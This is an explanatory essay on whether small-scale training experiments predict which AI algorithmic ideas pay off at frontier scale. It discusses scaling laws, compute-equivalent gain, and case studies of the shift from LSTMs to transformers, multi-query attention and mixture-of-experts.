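# Whether small-scale experiments reveal which AI algorithmic ideas pay off at frontier scale

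## What a small run can and cannot show about a large one

AI developers choose most of their methods by experimenting on small models. They first try a new layer design, a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) or a new mix of training text in a model that a few chips can train in hours, and only the ideas that do well move on to larger tests. What helps a small model often helps a large one too, as this practice assumes, but some ideas become more valuable as models grow, some lose their advantage, and some have a defect that appears only in large models. How well developers can predict this from small runs affects the cost of AI research. It also affects forecasts in which AI systems take over that research, because a system that could learn everything it needed from small runs could make progress with little waiting for more chips.

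Developers have little alternative to small experiments because large runs cost so much. The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Nobody trains such a model twice to compare two versions of one layer. Small models need disproportionately little compute, because compute grows with the square of a model's size when its training text grows with it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one run of a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

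Testing still takes a lot of compute in total. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth went to the final runs of released models. They put the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released, as well as experiments.

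### Compute, loss and the curve between them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Researchers count training compute in FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Most designs take about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) puts today's largest training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOPs, about 830,000 times as many.

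Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 2.5 that probability is about 8% (as a geometric average). Lower is better, and when developers plot the best loss they can reach against compute, the points usually fall close to a power law:

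$$L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. A formula like this, with constants fitted to real runs, is called a scaling law. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a fitted $\alpha$ of 0.093 for small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19%.

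### The usual procedure

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to building language models, includes the heading "Every big model starts with a small ablation". An ablation is an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest the same. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full version of the procedure for a public platform where researchers post new model designs with their test results. The paper describes the central step, comparing designs through scaling laws, as standard in industry.

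The researcher makes one change to a baseline, a design whose behaviour is already known. ArchSpace supplies small versions of two open models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, as baselines. The researcher trains both the baseline and the changed version on the same text at five budgets: $10^{18}$, $3\times10^{18}$, $10^{19}$, $3\times10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs, then fits a curve to each version's losses. If the changed version's curve is lower, the researcher tries the idea in a one-billion-parameter model, training it on about 150 billion tokens and then on 10 billion more with much longer passages, and tests it on tasks such as mathematics and question answering. A company building a frontier model would then add larger runs.

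Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, complicate the test. The main ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes between corrections. The version of the test that needs the least compute copies them from the baseline and trains one model per budget. A more careful version tries four to six model sizes at each budget, and the most careful one also searches for the best learning rate and batch size. Copying is reasonable when the change is slight, but after a large change the new design may look worse than it is because its settings were suited to the baseline. A proper search takes a lot of compute. For the billion-parameter Qwen3.5 baseline, Wang and colleagues used about $1.6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs on the search, more than ten times the compute for one run with the final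 settings.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A drop of 0.03 in loss is hard to value by itself, so researchers convert it into compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. The new method needs half as much compute if $f = 2$, and twice as much if $f = 0.5$. Researchers often quote a single number for the gain, which is the value of $f$ at whatever compute budget they used.

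The function follows directly from the two scaling laws. Suppose both methods have the same irreducible loss, the old one has reducible loss $aC^{-\alpha}$, and the new one has $bC^{-\beta}$. Equal performance means

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}.$$

Dividing by $b$ and raising both sides to the power $-1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{C}{f} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{-1/\beta} C^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

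When the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every compute budget. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, growing with compute when $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$ and shrinking when $\beta$ is smaller.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.08$ for the old method and $\beta = 0.10$ for the new one, so that $f$ grows as $C^{0.2}$. Suppose also that at $10^{18}$ FLOPs the new method needs twice the compute to match the old one.

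| Compute (FLOPs) | Gain $f(C)$ | Reducible loss of the new method against the old, at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.5 | 7% higher |
| $3.2\times10^{19}$ | 1.0 | equal |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.3 | 2% lower |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.2 | 11% lower |
| $10^{24}$ | 7.9 | 19% lower |

A laboratory that tested this idea only at $10^{18}$ FLOPs would discard it and miss an eightfold saving at $10^{24}$. Testing it at the five budgets of ArchSpace would be more informative. The new method's reducible loss would be 7%, 5% and 2% higher than the baseline's at the first three budgets, equal at the fourth and 2% lower at the fifth. This trend is more informative than the small advantage at the largest budget.

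The numbers in the table are invented, but the exponents are plausible. Gundlach and colleagues measured a wider gap between an older type of network (0.067) and the transformer (0.093), whose advantage grew with compute. They also raise the possibility that some methods hurt small models but help large ones, as in the table.

The assumption that both methods share the same irreducible loss is questionable. Gundlach and colleagues defend it by arguing that irreducible loss is a property of the text and should not depend on the model. If a new method leveled off at a higher loss than the old one, it could not reach some of the old method's losses with any amount of compute, and $f$ would be undefined there.

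### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

Loss curves are nearly flat, and on a flat curve a small vertical error becomes a large horizontal one. For a pure power law $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute $1/\alpha$ times as large:

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. The 40% figure is a first-order approximation. The exact calculation is that a 2% lower loss takes 50% more compute, and a 2% higher loss takes 33% less.

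The exponent of 0.05 can be consistent with the larger ones above, because some fits use the whole loss and others first subtract the irreducible part. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published values and finds that nearly all studies report about 0.05 when they fit the whole loss, while a well-known 2022 law that subtracts the irreducible part gives 0.154. These two values can describe the same curve. The 2022 law puts the irreducible loss at 1.69, so at a total loss of 2.5 only about a third of the loss is reducible, and a third of 0.154 is about 0.05. Anyone who converts loss into compute has to check which kind of exponent is in use, or the answer will be wrong by a factor of three.

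Because of this conversion, ordinary carelessness in tuning can look like a large difference in compute. Wang and colleagues trained the same billion-parameter model eleven times on the same text, varying only the learning rate and batch size. The worst final loss was 1% above the best, which at an exponent of 0.05 is equivalent to about 20% of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17 for a newer activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer) that is now common. That gain lowers the loss by only about 0.8%, so a careless choice of learning rate would hide it.

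*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that in three well-known model families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest model's performance with less than 10% error. That accuracy is respectable for a forecast but close to useless for comparing methods, because when loss scales with compute at an exponent of 0.05, a 10% error in loss is equivalent to a seven- or eightfold difference in compute. The paper also reports that chance differences between runs can be large enough that adding a bigger model sometimes makes the fitted law worse.

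### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether small experiments "work" may be asking whether an idea's gain is the same at both scales, whether small runs rank competing ideas as large runs would, or whether a trend across small runs predicts the size of the gain at large scale. These questions have different answers, sometimes for the same idea.

Whether the gain stays the same across sizes mostly affects how many tests a developer needs. Forethought points out that one test at one size would be enough to measure a gain known in advance to be constant, while a varying gain requires tests at many sizes. In practice nobody knows in advance, so developers have to test at many sizes anyway. A gain that varies but stays above 1 doesn't change which method is better.

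Ranking methods is easier than predicting the size of their gains, because only the sign of the difference has to be right. Even a noisy test will find a method that is far ahead. Rankings are less reliable when methods are close or their scaling curves cross. *Kunlun* (2026) compares designs for recommendation systems. Two of them tied at the smallest size, each improving on the baseline by 0.31%, so ranking them there would have been arbitrary. At 30 times the compute, one improved on the baseline by 0.79% and the other by 0.50%. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained small language models with two width-to-depth ratios and found that the fitted lines crossed. One ratio did better in the smallest models, and the other looked as good or slightly better at larger sizes, though the uncertainty bands overlapped too much to be sure.

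*DataDecide* (2025), a study of training data, found that the ranking of candidate datasets often changes with model size. A ranking at one size cannot predict these changes. Curves fitted through several sizes can in principle, but eight ways of fitting them did no better, for the compute they used, than ranking the candidates at a single size, because noise in the fits cancelled the gain. Even at a fixed size, the order can change before a run ends. In the sweep that Wang and colleagues ran, lower learning rates gave better results for most of training, but a higher one was best once the learning rate had decayed at the end. A researcher who stopped the runs early to save money would have picked the wrong setting.

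Extrapolating the size of a gain is the hardest of the three. In the worked example, if $f$ stays at 0.5 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, changing the new method's exponent from 0.10 to 0.095 or 0.105 changes the gain at $10^{24}$ from 8 to 4.4 or 13. Real extrapolations are similarly sensitive. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the combined gain from the methods they studied at 3,360 for 2023 budgets. When they varied the gap between their two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their small runs clearly showed that transformers were better than the older networks, but left the size of the gain uncertain by a factor of more than seventy.

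Forecasts from small runs become less certain the further they extrapolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, and that having to estimate the irreducible loss widens it further. There is also no settled method for choosing the pilot runs and fitting the curve. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared several combinations of methods on predictions at twenty times the largest pilot budget, and none was best for both language models and models that match images with text.

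Assumptions about the irreducible loss can even change which method is predicted to win at larger scale. Lourie and colleagues used small models to revisit an old dispute over whether a transformer's normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, should come before each layer's main computation ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). They fitted scaling laws at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm was better across the sizes they trained. The fitted curves put post-norm ahead at some larger size if each design had its own irreducible loss, but kept pre-norm ahead if the two shared one value. Both versions predicted the check runs about equally well, so the data could not show which forecast was right.

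The researchers chose pre-norm anyway, because it was easier to tune and because they trust a fitted law most near the data it was fitted to. The field had settled on the same choice by 2020, after nearly three years of argument. Their approach is a sensible way to read small experiments, but the case for it would be stronger if they had not known the accepted answer when they started.

### Predicting one recipe and choosing between two

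OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of extrapolation from small runs. Shortly after GPT-4 began training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss on a body of internal code by fitting a power law with an irreducible term to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Those predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Some other abilities remained hard to predict, including performance on a task where larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

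This is good evidence that loss can be predictable over a very long range, but much weaker evidence that small runs can pick the best method. OpenAI extrapolated from a single recipe, which it had engineered to behave predictably, and trained the small models in the same way as the large one. The prediction would have been just as accurate even if some other recipe would have done better.

Choosing between two designs also requires more precision than forecasting the loss of one. Wang and colleagues extrapolated their two baselines to as much as ten times the largest budget they had fitted, and every prediction was within 0.5% of the measured loss, which is excellent for a forecast. But the predictions were up to 0.3% too high for Qwen3.5 and up to 0.5% too low for OLMo3. A comparison based on the two curves could therefore have favored OLMo3 by about 0.8%, equivalent to 16% of compute, which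 is roughly the gain from the newer activation function. These figures are approximate because the test runs had different budgets. Errors do not always add up like this, because two designs that share their data and training setup may also share some errors, which cancel when the designs are compared.

Testing a new idea also takes more work than forecasting the loss of an established recipe. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, separates predicting the best loss that a design can reach from predicting the size and settings that reach it. It treats comparing designs as a nested optimization, in which the inner step finds the best version of each design for a given budget and the outer step compares those versions. Developers working with an established recipe have already done the inner step, perhaps over several generations of models, but those with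 a new idea have to start from the beginning and decide how much compute to spend before knowing whether the idea is any good.

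## From LSTMs to transformers, a gain that grows with compute

Until 2017 the strongest language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, a list of numbers that it partly overwrites at every step, so information from the start of a passage can be lost before it is needed. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on whichever ones help with the next prediction. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best-known case of an idea whose value seems to grow with compute. The main measurement comes from a paper by Gundlach and colleagues, revised in November 2026, in which no model had more than 30 million parameters.

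### The 22,000-fold estimate

The number they set out to explain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who estimated how fast training methods had improved by fitting one formula to published results for about 230 language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $Y$ the year of publication. The exponential terms represent better methods, which lower the loss a little more each year for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. In the preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and noted that they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold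 in their data.

The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years implies a total gain of anywhere from about 17 million-fold down to about 190-fold. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since accepted another criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is that the formula treats all laboratories as equally good in any given year. Dropping that assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

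The more important assumption here is that progress depends on the date alone, so in any one year a tiny model and a huge one get the same benefit. But physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so a single method whose advantage grew with compute would look, in this data, like a steady stream of new methods. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred formula, so the published results couldn't settle whether the gains depended on scale.

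### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues used controlled experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and current components, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and retuned the learning rate after each swap. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

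| Current component | Older equivalent | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each main computation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
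| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse-square-root schedule | under 1.05 |

A position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens. Together, the changes the team tested, including the switch from the LSTM, accounted for less than a tenfold gain at this scale. Changes that are hard to test in tiny models added less than another tenfold, according to estimates from other papers. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

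The gains from individual changes also don't multiply. Researchers usually assume that a method with a gain of 2 and another with a gain of 3 will together give 6. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured 1.33. For the full change from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7, and they measured 7.9.

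Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another. An old part may work less well in a new design than in its original one, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed. The choice of optimizer fits this explanation, since Adam improves transformers but most of the best LSTMs used a simpler optimizer.

The two comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. The prediction is too high by a factor of 2.7 in both, so the second mostly repeats the shortfall of the first. The measured gains also depend on the method of measurement. Scaling laws fitted across many sizes give 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9, according to a note in the revised paper. The single-component gains apparently came from individual curves, so it is fairer to compare the predicted 3.55 with the measured 2.7, which makes the prediction only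 about 30% too high.

A separate experiment found a larger shortfall. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's site in September 2026, crossed yearly model recipes with yearly public datasets. From 2019 to 2025, the recipes gained a factor of 3.7 and the datasets a factor of 12, which would give a combined factor of 44 if the gains multiplied. Measured together, they gained a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. A developer who combines ideas tested separately at small scale should expect less than the product of their individual gains, though how much less is hard to say.

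### A gap that widens

Since the small gains could not explain the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether any of them grew with compute. They trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs at eight widths, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 11 million for the LSTMs. Each model was trained on 40 tokens of web text per parameter. They tuned every architecture with the same effort, searching for the best learning rate at four or more sizes and using a fitted trend to set it for the others. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

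The lines for the modern and retro transformers were nearly parallel, as were those for Adam and SGD. The gains from the modern transformer and from Adam are therefore close to scale-invariant, at least in this range. The LSTM's line was clearly flatter than the transformer's, with an exponent of 0.067 compared with 0.093.

Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 means cutting the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a ratio of 1.36. An LSTM, with an exponent of 0.067, needs $1.36^{1/0.067}$, or about 98 times as much compute, to do this. A transformer, with an exponent of 0.093, needs $1.36^{1/0.093}$, or about 27 times as much. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows by a factor of 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29, the figure that Gundlach and colleagues report for the stricter threshold.

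The same arithmetic suggests that the figure of 29 is partly an extrapolation. The paper matches a loss of 5.3 to a transformer trained with about $10^{15}$ FLOPs. An LSTM on the fitted lines would then need nearly $8\times10^{17}$ FLOPs to reach 4.4, but Epoch AI puts all the LSTM runs in the first version below $10^{17}$. Both gaps come from the same pair of fitted lines, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

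Extending the lines further, to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of 77. Including the other methods brings the total to 3,360 for 2023. These totals have changed considerably since the paper's first version in November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, and the abstract published by the conference still gives the old total.

| | First version | Revised version |
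|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| The same at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| The same at 2017 budgets | 91 | 77 |
| Total gain from all methods by 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share of the log gain from scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The gaps in the top rows barely changed but the total halved, as one would expect when a long extrapolation magnifies small changes in a fit.

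The share in the last row counts two scale-dependent changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training text. It is a share of the logarithm of the total gain, because the gains multiply. The two changes together give a gain of about 1,270-fold, and everything else multiplies that by about 2.6 to reach the total of 3,360. Most of the 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The team took their gain from the literature as a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought cites later studies in which that gain also grows with compute. If they are right, the scale-dependent share is higher.

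On a log scale, 3,360 accounts for about four-fifths of the 22,000, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. This agreement is weak support because Ho's interval runs from 190 to 17 million, so a total of 500 or 500,000 would also have fallen within it. The difference between the two slopes is better evidence for scale-dependence.

### Rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way with no new algorithmic ideas, each trained with more compute than the last. Against an LSTM, the gain keeps rising, by 63% a year in the first version's estimate. If mixture-of-experts gives a flat twofold gain, measured progress is zero against a dense transformer, which uses all of its parameters for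 every token.

Steven Byrnes gives a simpler example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets. If the field had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips, it would appear, by Ho's method, to have made another tenfold algorithmic improvement by 2025. Byrnes finds this a confusing way to count, since by assumption the algorithms did not improve in those seven years.

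Forethought calculates from the first version's numbers that the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold along the path that frontier compute actually took, but only 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, and later progress looks modest without it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a 3.7-fold gain from six years of improvements to model recipes, starting from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. That experiment is a useful second check because it scored models on benchmark questions instead of loss, but it stopped at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, so it could also miss gains that appear only at larger scale.

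The relevant baseline for someone choosing between methods today is the current recipe. A compute-equivalent gain of 3,360 over an LSTM is of historical interest to a lab that has trained only transformers for years.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describes the first version as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude, and adds that the scale-dependence might itself depend on scale. If so, lines that look straight in tiny models could bend at larger scales. He also reports, after talking to Gundlach, that the runs were so small because the project was short of compute.

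The LSTM's fitted line is less well supported than the transformer's. In the first version, the fits used only results above $10^{16}$ FLOPs, and the LSTM runs ended below $10^{17}$, so the LSTM's slope was fitted over less than a tenfold range of compute. The transformer's exponent is supported by another group's earlier measurements, which fell between 0.092 and 0.106 in a similar setup. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work to compare with their LSTM result.

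The networks were also unusual. In the smallest models, the vocabulary table holds nearly all the parameters (50,257 tokens at 32 numbers each come to 1.6 million), leaving few for the layers being compared. As the models grew, the transformers became both wider and deeper, while the LSTMs became wider but kept a single layer. One layer did better than two at these sizes, but it might be a poor choice at a frontier budget, and an LSTM that could grow deeper might have a steeper slope.

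Tuning is probably the biggest worry. The team's inherited recipe for LSTMs included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. Dropout does harm when there is plenty of text, and removing it cut the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. At the LSTM's fitted exponent, that improvement corresponds to roughly eight times the compute, about as much as the whole gap to the transformer at a loss of 5.3. The team caught this problem, but they acknowledge that searching for better settings at every size could narrow the gap or change the slopes. As a warning, they cite SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for transformers until a 2025 study found settings at which the difference was very small.

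The comparison also depends on passage length. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained both kinds of network on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect of a network with a fixed-size memory. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, so their transformers had little opportunity to show this advantage. But their LSTMs learned from errors over stretches of just 32 tokens, which limited how far back they could learn to remember. These two choices bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which has the larger effect.

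The results show a flat slope only for the LSTM as it existed before the transformer, not for this whole family of networks. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with a modernized LSTM, the xLSTM. At a given compute budget, the best xLSTM has more parameters than the best transformer and performs better, because its way of combining information across tokens takes less computation.

The assumption that both networks have the same irreducible loss is well supported. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) found this to be true of LSTMs and transformers trained on recorded speech.

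The estimated 77-fold gain for 2017 is well above the range found by Ho and colleagues, who put the transformer's own gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The first version of the Gundlach paper attributes a gain of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but that figure comes from an older translation experiment they quote, in which a transformer matched an earlier network with 61 times less compute. Ho's formula assumes the transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every scale, so the 7.2 and 77 estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the gain for 2017 could be anywhere from about 10 to about 100. The total for 2023 is even less certain, because it ranged from 485 to 35,860 when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter.

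### What a tiny run would have shown

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent method may look modest in small models, so researchers may struggle to recognize it before they commit a lot of compute. This seems too pessimistic for the transformer. Its gain of 7.9 was small compared with the later gains of hundreds or thousands, but it was more than four times the largest gain in the table of single components. The transformer runs behind that figure took about $10^{15}$ FLOPs, which one current data-center chip can perform in seconds. A laboratory that had screened all of these ideas at that size would have ranked the transformer first.

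The trend was also visible at small scale, since the two lines fitted to runs below $10^{18}$ FLOPs already had different slopes. A researcher who had compared several sizes would have had reason to expect the transformer's lead to grow, and could have chosen it without knowing how large the gain would eventually be.

There are two reasons for caution about this. The 7.9 figure is for a transformer with years of later improvements. The version available in 2017 was closer to the retro transformer, whose lead over the LSTM works out at only about 2.2 when measured on individual training curves. Careless tuning could easily have hidden a lead of that size, given how much difference a single dropout setting made. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LSTMs and other older networks were more efficient than transformers at small scale, so the ranking may have varied between small tests.

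More compute would have made it easier to choose transformers over LSTMs. Forethought points out that at today's budgets even a badly built transformer would obviously be better than an LSTM, since it might be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Larger runs make up for poor tuning and for poor judgment about which ideas deserve more work.

There is a separate dispute over whether finding algorithmic advances requires large runs. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the largest advances in the field's history could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions and took large amounts of compute to develop. A commenter replied that the three largest advances it identifies all began at tiny scale, but granted that the versions used today probably benefited from larger experiments.

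## Multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts, and how much compute discovery took

The dispute over whether discovery needs large runs is mostly about three advances: the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted these and several others by how their gains change with compute. Henry Josephson, who was on the team, based the argument of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* on that study. The papers that introduced the ideas describe their experiments in enough detail to check how much compute was used.

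### Sharing keys and values

In attention, the model turns each token into a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the more closely a key matches, the more of that token's value the model uses. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head normally has its own keys and values.

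A model that is generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, and it has to read the whole cache again for every new token. Training avoids this because the text is already known, so the model can process all positions at once. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how much memory a chip must read per arithmetic operation during generation. With $n$ tokens in the passage, $d$ numbers representing each token, $h$ heads and $b$ passages generated together, the ratio is, up to constant factors,

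$$\frac{n}{d}+\frac{1}{b}\ \text{ with separate keys and values},\qquad \frac{1}{d}+\frac{n}{dh}+\frac{1}{b}\ \text{ with shared ones.}$$

Chips do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they read memory, so a ratio near 1 leaves them mostly idle. Multi-query attention keeps a separate query for each head but shares one set of keys and values across all heads, which divides the $n/d$ term by $h$.

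Shazeer tested this in a translation model with 211 million parameters and eight heads. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training speed barely changed. The cache shrank only eightfold, so some of the twelvefold speedup must have another cause. Quality was slightly worse. In a language model with 192 million parameters, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 29.9 to 30.2. The loss was therefore 0.3% higher, which is equivalent to losing roughly 6% of training compute if loss scales with compute with an exponent of 0.05.

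### Sending each token to a few experts

Between its attention steps, a transformer passes each token through a feed-forward network, which handles tokens one at a time. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

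Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. Experts the router doesn't select need no computation, so a developer can add parameters with almost no increase in FLOPs per token.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. At about the same compute per token, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than models without routing. Multiplying the paper's training times, chip counts and chip speeds gives about $6\times10^{17}$ FLOPs for the high-capacity model that used the least compute. After the same number of passes through the data, that model did slightly better than the best published LSTM, which had taken about $7\times10^{18}$ FLOPs.

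In a mixture-of-experts model, the router tends to favor a few experts, which then train faster and receive even more tokens. Adding a penalty for uneven use lowered perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6 in a model with 256 experts. Someone who tried routing without the penalty could easily have given up on mixture-of-experts.

### The study by Sanderson and colleagues

Sanderson and colleagues call an advance compute-independent if its gain is roughly the same at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps much more at high compute. They classify the transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, as compute-dependent. They classify layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention in chunks that fit in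 a chip's fastest memory, as compute-independent.

Estimates from published results put the compute-equivalent gain at 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, compared with about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary encoding. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain.

These estimates are poor evidence that the large gains required large training runs. The transformer's figure of 20 comes from a translation model trained with $3.3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, which matched an older system that had used $7.7\times10^{19}$. The figure of 11 for mixture-of-experts comes from dividing the training hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 by those of DeepSeek-V3, but the two models differ in many ways besides mixture-of-experts.

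The team also ran its own tests on small GPT-2 models. The first version of the study used a model of about 165 million parameters. In that model, layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method that version tested. The revised paper adds sparse attention and uses two model sizes.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million | Lowest loss at about 110 million |
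|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.542 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.535 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 | 3.418 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 | 3.532 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 | 3.498 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 | 3.398 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 | 3.287 |

The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. FlashAttention gives mathematically the same result as ordinary attention, so its gain of 1.06 in the smaller model is probably noise.

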